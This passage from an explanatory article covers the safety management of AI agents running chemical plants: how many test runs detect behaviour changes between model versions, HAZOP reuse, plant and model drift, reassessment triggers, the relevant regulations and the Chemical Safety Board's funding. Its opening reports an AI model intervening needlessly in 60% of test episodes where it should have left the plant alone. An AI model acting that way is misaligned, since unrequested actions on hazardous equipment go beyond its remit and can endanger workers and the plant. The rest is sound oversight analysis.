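Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort intervened needlessly in 60% of the episodes where it should have done nothing. If a new version did so in 80%, a company would need about 80 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Alhazmi's costs, 80 runs come to less than $200. The company could also run ten every night to check for unannounced changes by the provider. This would give it 80 runs every eight days and cost about $8,500 a year.

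Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 runs of each version. If four successive updates each add five percentage points, an 80-run test will probably miss every increase, and the agent will still end up at 80%. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one the hazard team studied as well as with the previous version. That is another reason to keep the old model, or at least a full record of its test results.

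The HAZOP needs less repetition than the tests. In the reflux drum worksheet, a new model may change how likely the agent is to choose the wrong setpoint, but it does not change what happens to the drum afterwards or whether the level trip works, so the entries for consequences and safeguards remain valid. Someone still has to ask whether the new model can fail in ways the team did not consider, particularly if it can write longer plans or use more tools.

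Changes to the plant can make an unchanged agent unsafe. For example, the drum's permitted range of 27 to 33 kmol leaves about ten minutes before the high-level trip if the distillate pump stops at a flow of 73.2 kmol an hour. If the company raises production by 20% and the distillate flow rises in proportion, liquid accumulates at 87.8 kmol an hour, and the drum goes from 33 kmol to the trip in 8.4 minutes. An engineer would have to lower the top of the range to just under 31 kmol to restore the ten minutes. Nobody working on the agent would notice that the warning time had shrunk, and the people reviewing the production increase might not know that the range exists. The form for a plant change needs a question about which of the agent's limits, stored facts and test scenarios depend on the equipment.

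### Drift

Engineers use "drift" both for a change in a model's behaviour and for a plant's movement away from the conditions in which the model was tested. A language model with fixed weights does not learn from the plant, so the agent's knowledge can become outdated as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and feeds vary, even if no one has changed anything on purpose.

Systems that keep learning during operation are a more serious problem. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for the British nuclear regulator, explains that the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this likely to be infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes that training stops before the system goes into service. Online learning also affects LOPA because, according to Wiggins and Hume, it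 may change how often the safety system has to act, so the study's assumptions hold only for a limited time. A plant agent that writes notes for its own later use is a milder case. Its weights stay fixed, but its decisions next month may depend on what it wrote today, so the notes need the same control as retrieved documents.

Chambers, who proposed "drift" as a guide word, argues for replacing one-time assessments with management throughout the system's life, in which certain events trigger a reassessment. The case for this is strong, because the five-year interval between revalidations was suited to equipment that changes slowly, and a company that updates its model every six months would go through ten versions in that time. But Chambers warns that both scheduled and event-triggered reassessments can miss some risks that vary over time.

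Both points can be true, because a trigger only works if somebody measures what sets it off. Trips are too rare to be very useful, and so are major disturbances if the plant has only 12 a year. But Alhazmi's agent would make 4,380 routine checks a year. If it had to predict a few measurements each time, engineers could compare the predictions with the actual readings. A growing error would show that the plant, the sensors or the model had changed, though not which. Other sensible triggers are a rise in the share of proposals that the validator rejects, a feed outside the tested range, an unexpected demand on the safety system, and a near miss at another plant that uses the same model.

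A trigger also needs a response agreed on beforehand. The simplest is to limit the agent to giving advice until an engineer has found the cause. At Institute, the warning signs were in the laboratory results, but no result automatically stopped the restart.

### The rules in late 2026

None of the main rules and standards specifies how much retesting a new model version needs. Most of them cover an agent with control authority in some way, often without mentioning AI.

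In the US, OSHA's process safety management rule applies to processes involving hazardous chemicals above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. Besides management of change, it requires companies to inspect and test their controls, which can reasonably include an agent, and to document the results. A company must begin an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, so a near miss caused by an agent would count. The company must also give the hazard team all the information the team needs, even trade secrets. This duty binds the employer and not the model's provider, so a plant that rents its model may have no information about it to hand over. The rule does not mention AI or set a test for it.

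The EU's Seveso III directive and Britain's COMAH regulations, which implement it, require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to have a safety management system with procedures for planning modifications. Larger sites also need a safety report, which the operator must review at least every five years, and earlier if a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards or if new technical knowledge justifies it. The law therefore already contains the kind of trigger Chambers wants, but operators must decide whether a new prompt or model is significant, and there are no criteria specific to AI.

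The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the 2004 American edition of IEC 61511, which requires a procedure for reviewing and approving any modification to a safety instrumented system other than a replacement in kind. An agent that only moves setpoints is outside the safety system, so replacing its model does not modify that system. The standard also requires companies to compare the actual number of demands on each safety function with the number assumed in the study. That comparison would eventually reveal an agent that causes too many trips, but only after the trips have occurred.

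ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on functional safety and AI, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can affect it, for instance by increasing the demands on it. Most plant agents belong in the second group. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this work into requirements. Neither document replaces a study of the particular plant.

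The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that need an outside conformity assessment. The Act does not list chemical production as critical infrastructure. An agent that optimises a chemical plant could therefore be exempt from these duties, while an AI-based shutdown function at a gas supplier probably would not be. The Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property, so calling an agent an optimiser isn't enough to keep it out of that category.

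The Act also comes closest to dealing with model updates. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, but not after changes that the provider described in advance. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies will need to check the text in force before relying on either set of dates.

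In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and ensure the system can fail safely. They are sceptical of using language models for safety decisions. This is the most direct official advice on the subject, but it is voluntary, and it doesn't include failure rates, test sizes or a method for deciding which part of a HAZOP to repeat.

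A company could satisfy most of these rules with a fairly thin review of each update. The practical answer is for the company to add its own rule to the site's management of change procedure, requiring a named approver, a test result and a way to restore the previous version for any change listed in the table above.

### Does the Chemical Safety Board still operate?

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accidents at Institute, Texas City and Toledo, and would be the obvious body to explain the first serious American accident involving an AI agent in a plant. It still appears to be operating, but its funding is uncertain. Congress gave it $14 million to last until 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. For fiscal year 2027, the President's budget would eliminate its funding, according to the Board's *Budget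 Request FY 2027*, while a House bill would provide $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

In September 2026 the board published a report on an explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. According to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), somebody had opened valves by mistake and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace, causing $95 million in damage. The evidence of later activity is weaker and comes from a small news site. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in late November that the board had repeated a warning about equipment for isolating leaks remotely.

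Anyone investigating an accident involving an agent will need the exact model version, settings, prompt, documents and data summary from that day. OSHA's rule requires companies to keep incident investigation reports for five years, but it does not require them to keep the model, which a provider may withdraw during that time.
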